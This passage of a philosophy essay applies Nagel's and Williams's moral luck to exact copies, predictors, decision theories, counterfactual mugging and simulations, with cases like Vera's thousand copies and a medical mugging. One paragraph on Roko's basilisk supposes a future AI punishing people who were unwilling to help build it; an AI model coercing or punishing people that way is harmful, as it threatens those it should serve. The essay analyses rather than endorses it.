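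Yet we often do. Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, distinguishes four kinds of luck that affect our judgments, which now have standard names:

- Resultant luck is luck in how things turn out. Two drivers neglect to have their brakes checked, and a child runs in front of one of them and dies. That driver will blame himself for a death, and the other will blame himself only for carelessness.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations you face. A man who left Germany for Argentina on business in 1930 leads a quiet life there, but might have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed.
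- Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person you are. We condemn an envious man as envious even if he congratulates his rivals warmly, although he had little say in his temperament.
- Causal luck is luck in how earlier circumstances determine what you do. A murderer's genes and upbringing may have made his crime inevitable. This is the old problem of free will.

Judging people only by their intentions doesn't solve the problem, because luck can affect intentions too. A coughing fit can interrupt a decision, just as a bird can stop a bullet. Nagel concludes that if we apply the control principle consistently, the area of genuine agency shrinks to "an extensionless point". He doesn't think we can simply reject the principle, because it seems right in each new case, and he suspects the problem has no solution.

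So moral luck may be inescapable even if nobody has any copies. Philosophers have written very little connecting moral luck with acausal influence. Neither Nagel nor Williams discusses copies or predictors, so applying their distinctions to such cases goes beyond what they claimed.

### A thousand copies

Suppose Vera and Will each pour a can of paint thinner into a stream to save themselves a trip to the recycling centre. Each makes one person downstream ill for a day. They had the same reasons and knew the same facts, but Vera has a thousand exact copies on distant planets, each beside a similar stream, and all of them pour away their thinner too. Neither Vera nor Will has any idea that copies exist. There are at least three ways to count the harm:

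| What we count | Vera | Will |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses the person causes | 1 | 1 |
| Illnesses that depend on the person's choice, causally or not | 1,001 | 1 |
| An equal share of all the illnesses | 1 | 1 |

A causal theorist uses the first row and finds no difference that luck could explain. Someone who thinks that Vera's choice settles what her copies do may prefer the second row. Vera then has resultant luck, like the driver whose path the child crossed. She may also have constitutive luck. If people with a common way of thinking have more counterparts, an eccentric does less harm than a conventional person who makes the same selfish choice.

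The second row connects each of the 1,001 polluters with 1,001 illnesses, which makes 1,002,001 in total, although only 1,001 people fell ill. The third row avoids this by dividing the harm equally. But Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejects this "share-of-the-total" view and asks what difference an act makes compared with the alternatives. Such differences don't have to add up to the total. If it takes two people to pull someone out of a river, each of them makes a difference of one life, although only one life is saved. So the excess total doesn't count against using the second row to decide what Vera should do, but it is a problem for assigning blame, because a court that sentenced each polluter for 1,001 illnesses would punish every illness 1,001 times.

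Ordinary life has cases like Vera's. A dangerous mistake in a cookbook does more harm if the book sells well, which the author doesn't control. But the author's mistake causes all of that harm, whereas nothing Vera does reaches the other streams.

Counting the copies can also make some luck matter less. Suppose Vera drives recklessly, with a 1% chance of killing a pedestrian. If she is the only one, she will probably kill nobody. If a thousand copies make the same choice and meet different traffic, about ten people will die, and the chance that nobody dies is only about 1 in 23,000. Whether anyone was in Vera's own path hardly affects the total, although the number of copies would still be a matter of luck. Wilkinson (2022) reaches a related conclusion about choice in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, arguing that on plausible empirical assumptions, evidential decision theory (EDT)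 implies that people making moral decisions should be neutral towards risk.

### One person among many

Parfit also considered cases in which several people together cause harm. In one of his examples, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither man's shot makes a difference to whether he dies. In 1984 he thought that each man still acts wrongly, because his act is one of a set that together does harm. Philosophers have disputed whether this claim is consistent with the rest of his view. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), one critic, Eggleston, thinks the claim commits Parfit to saying that merely taking part in something can matter morally.

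Parfit (1988) withdrew the claim in a rough draft, *What We Together Do*. He now thought that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. He discussed a case in which two people each choose A or B. The outcome is best if both choose B, second best if both choose A, and bad if they choose differently. Suppose both choose A. Each has acted rightly, because he did the best he could given what the other did, though we might add that together they acted wrongly. We would not be blaming anyone by adding this, because Parfit thought that only individuals can deserve blame.

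The draft relies on the rule that when I ask what I should do, your act is part of my circumstances. Vera should therefore treat the pollution of the other streams as given, like the weather. But the rule is less convincing for exact copies. If Parfit's two people were copies with the same inputs, they could not choose differently, and Carlsmith would say that neither should treat the other's choice as fixed. What I should do would then be the same as what we should do. Soares would go further and say that a single mind polluted 1,001 streams.

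Most correlated agents are not exact copies, and a choice might change each one's probability of acting by only one in a million. Parfit held that we should not ignore an act just because its effects on a large number of people are imperceptible. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepted this conclusion but found Parfit's arguments for it highly questionable. If Parfit's conclusion is right, a tiny influence on each of a billion agents could also matter to what we should do, though this wouldn't settle how much blame we deserve.

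In ordinary ethics, some facts about a person already depend on what others do. In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, McMahan (2021) asks whether it is permissible to kill someone who would otherwise inflict a tiny harm on each of very many people. His answer seems to depend on what other people are doing, even if the attacker's act is the same.

### Paying for a branch that never happened

An updateless agent pays in a counterfactual mugging even though she knows the coin has landed the wrong way. A medical version makes this a moral question. A doctor has one dose of a cure, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it gives her 1,000 doses if it expects that she would have handed over her dose on heads. The coin lands heads, she hands over the dose, and her patient dies. Her policy has saved nobody, although its expected value was 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1 = 499.5 lives.

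If the coin had landed tails, the same doctor with the same policy would have saved a thousand people without facing a hard choice. Nagel would presumably call this circumstantial luck, because the coin determines which test she faces. A hospital can have similar luck when it keeps its last dose for an emergency that never comes and loses a patient as a result. Unlike the doctor, who decides after seeing the coin, the hospital has to decide before it knows whether the emergency will come.

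Her critics can say, without appealing to luck, that she knew the coin had landed heads and let her patient die for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher David Enoch's comparison with a basketball coach who has to choose a player for the last shot. We judge the coach by how well she chose given her situation, whether or not the shot goes in. Causal and evidential theorists would say that the doctor chose badly given her situation. An updateless reasoner would judge her policy by how well it does across all the situations she might have faced. These theorists disagree about what she had reason to do, but they can agree that we shouldn't judge her by how the coin landed.

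On tails, the predictor rewards the doctor for something she would have done on heads. This resembles the view of the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who rejects nearly all moral luck. Zimmerman holds that the man in Argentina is as blameworthy as a Nazi collaborator if he would freely have done the same things in Germany, even though there is nothing in particular that he is responsible for. Nathan Hanna objects with the case of Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful utopia and never developed the traits she would need to resist tyranny. She would collaborate if she lived under the Nazis, but she doesn't seem as culpable as actual collaborators.

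In a large enough universe, someone very like the man in Argentina stayed in Germany and ran a camp. If Zimmerman is right, the man in Argentina was already just as blameworthy as that person, so that person's existence makes no difference. If Zimmerman is wrong, it is hard to see why a distant stranger's crimes should count against the man in Argentina.

### Meeting an idea, or living in a simulation

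Roko's basilisk is supposed to threaten mainly people who have heard of it. Suppose two neighbours are equally unwilling to help build an AI, and only one of them has read Roko's post. If an AI one day punished her for being unwilling, she would have been unlucky in her circumstances, but this would be ordinary bad luck because the punishment wouldn't make her a worse person than her neighbour.

If reading the post had given her a duty, that would be moral luck. Ignorance is often an excuse, and learning something can take the excuse away. This often happens without any AI. In an example by Philip Swenson, Alice walks along a river and rescues a drowning child. Claire would probably have done the same, but she meets nobody, so she gets no credit.

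Swenson argues that this isn't unfair, because Alice also risked blame. Suppose she had a 90% chance of completing the rescue, and would deserve 10 units of praise if she succeeded and 90 units of blame if she failed. Her expected desert was 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as Claire's. But people can be to blame for carelessly failing to notice an opportunity, and they then do worse than Claire without having chosen anything. In any case, Roko's reader acquires a duty only if his argument gives her one, and a threat that an AI probably has no reason to carry out doesn't seem to create one.

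Suppose a woman pushes a man off a bridge, unaware that she lives in a simulation and that the man has no experiences. She has killed nobody. This is resultant luck, like that of a gunman whose victim was wearing a bulletproof vest, and we could blame her for attempted murder. If the simulated man did have experiences, she has killed somebody, and the fact that they both lived in a simulation does not excuse her.

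Dr. Evil's duplicate remembers crimes that took place before it existed. Its constitutive luck is worse than ours, because it has the character that led to those crimes but did nothing to form that character. We could condemn the duplicate for its cruelty, as we condemn the envious man for his envy, without holding it responsible for the crimes. Someone who thinks the duplicate is the same person as Dr. Evil would disagree.

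### Judging the choice

The standard way to resist moral luck comes from Kant, who thought that a good will would keep its full worth even if it achieved nothing. On this view, we should judge Vera and Will by their intentions and by what they had reason to believe, so they are equally to blame.

Parfit reaches a similar view about blame from a theory that evaluates acts by their consequences. In a case he discusses, water is rising and ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, with equal probability. You can close only one of three gates. The first saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, the second does the reverse, and the third saves nine wherever they are. You should close the third, even though you know that one of the other gates would save all ten. Parfit calls this act subjectively right but objectively wrong, and he thinks blame should depend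 on whether an act is subjectively wrong. Vera had no reason to believe she had copies, so she is not to blame for what they did.

This defence is weaker if Vera knew about her copies. If she also accepted EDT, she expected 1,001 people to fall ill if she poured the thinner away, while Will expected one. A Kantian could then blame her more than Will because she went ahead despite expecting a worse outcome. She didn't choose to have copies, but she still had to take them into account once she knew about them, just as a driver has to brake when he sees a pedestrian in front of him.

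Another reply, from Zimmerman, separates what someone is responsible for from how blameworthy she is. A successful murderer is responsible for a death and a failed one isn't, but the two may be equally blameworthy. Similarly, Vera could be responsible for 1,001 illnesses without being any more blameworthy than Will.

An argument by Matt Talbert supports this separation. In one case, two assassins shoot a victim whom either shot would have killed. In another, both shots are needed to kill the victim. Carolina Sartorio and Sarah Bernstein think that people are more blameworthy if they contribute more to an outcome. But theories of causation disagree about which assassins contributed more. Talbert finds it implausible that we must settle this before deciding how blameworthy the assassins are. The same seems true of decision theory. A judge who switched from causal decision theory to EDT would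 have no reason to decide that Vera was a thousand times worse than he had thought.

Robert Hartman thinks it is unstable to accept that luck in circumstances affects blame but deny that luck in results does. He describes three would-be murderers with the same plan. One sneezes and never pulls the trigger, one fires but hits a bird, and one kills her target. If the sneeze makes the first less blameworthy than the second, he argues, the bird should make the second less blameworthy than the third. One reply is that neither the sneeze nor the bird affects blame.

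### Control without causing

If Carlsmith is right that you control what an exact copy of you does, then under the control principle we can judge Vera for what her copies do. If he is wrong, she doesn't control their choices, and under the principle we shouldn't judge her for them. Either way, someone who accepts the principle doesn't have to treat the copies' choices as a new source of moral luck. Vera doesn't control the number of copies on either view, but that number affects her blameworthiness only if the copies' acts count as hers and the amount of harm affects how much she is to blame.

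Carlsmith's argument relies on compatibilism about free will, and many compatibilists hold that you control an act as long as you can recognise good reasons and respond to them. A cause excuses you only if it takes away this ability. Vera's copies don't affect her ability, so she can't excuse herself by pointing out that they all poured their thinner away too.

It is less clear that her control extends to them. Suppose one copy notices a sign saying that people drink from its stream, and takes its thinner home. Vera sees no sign and pours hers away. The copy responded to a reason Vera never had. This suggests that each controls only its own act, and that we fail to notice this when their surroundings are identical. A defender of functional decision theory could answer that the sign gave the copy a different input, so the example doesn't show who controls what when the inputs are the same.

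For agents who are only similar, the case for shared responsibility is much weaker. Carlsmith considers someone who reads about prison camps in the First World War and hopes that the guards were kind. If her kindness is correlated with theirs, she may have a weak reason to be kind herself. But if she is cruel, nobody would blame her for the guards' cruelty, because the guards chose to be cruel. Her choice can be evidence about what they did without making her responsible for it. An evidential reasoner can accept this and still consider the evidence when deciding how to act.

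### Accepting moral luck

Other philosophers accept that luck affects what we deserve and see nothing wrong with this, a position Nagel describes as brazening it out. On this view, a man who murdered someone is responsible for murder, however easily things might have gone differently. Nagel thinks this position fails to explain why the control principle keeps seeming right.

Michael Otsuka tries to keep part of the principle. He thinks you are blameworthy only if you could have avoided all blame, but that if you take a wrongful risk, you are more blameworthy when it turns out badly. Vera could have gone to the recycling centre, so she meets his condition. Whether the distant illnesses add to her blame would depend on whether they were part of the risk she took.

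Michael Moore suggests that we confuse lack of control with freakishness. A gunman who hits his target didn't control the wind, but his success wasn't a fluke. It is unclear how this distinction applies to Vera, because having a thousand copies would be freakish on Earth but normal in an infinite universe.

People may also believe in less moral luck than philosophers have assumed. In studies by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, participants who compared two cases that differed only in outcome tended to judge both agents equally blameworthy. Participants who saw only one case were harsher when the outcome was worse, but almost entirely because they thought the agent had been more negligent.

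Williams was more interested in how people can justify their choices to themselves. In his paper, which Information Philosopher reproduces, a painter loosely based on Gauguin leaves his family to pursue his art. Williams argues that only success could justify this. If the painter turned out to have no talent, he would have been wrong to go. If an injury on the way to Tahiti ended his career, he would never know whether he had been wrong.

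We could apply this distinction to someone who cooperates with her twin because she expects the twin to think as she does. If a power cut stops the twin's payment from arriving, her plan fails, but the failure doesn't show that she was wrong about the twin. If the twin defects, the failure does show that she was wrong, and it lies partly in another person. Williams thinks such cases are more typical than Gauguin's, and gives the example of Anna Karenina, whose hopes depended on Vronsky as well as on herself. But two people can differ in ways that a person and an exact copy with the same inputs can't, so someone who cooperates with such a copy is less exposed to this kind of luck.

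Williams also describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams calls agent-regret, which a bystander won't. We would try to comfort him, but have doubts about a driver who got over it too easily. On Williams's account, you can feel agent-regret only about your own past acts, or acts in which you see yourself as a participant. If Vera learned about the other streams, she might feel agent-regret about all of them if she agreed with Soares, and only about her own if she thought of the copies as other people.

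There is also a feeling between these two. Nagel mentions Americans who opposed the Vietnam War from the start and still felt compromised, as citizens, by their country's crimes, though they were not responsible for them and probably could not have stopped them. Vera might feel similarly implicated in what her copies did, even if she was sure she was to blame only for her own stream.
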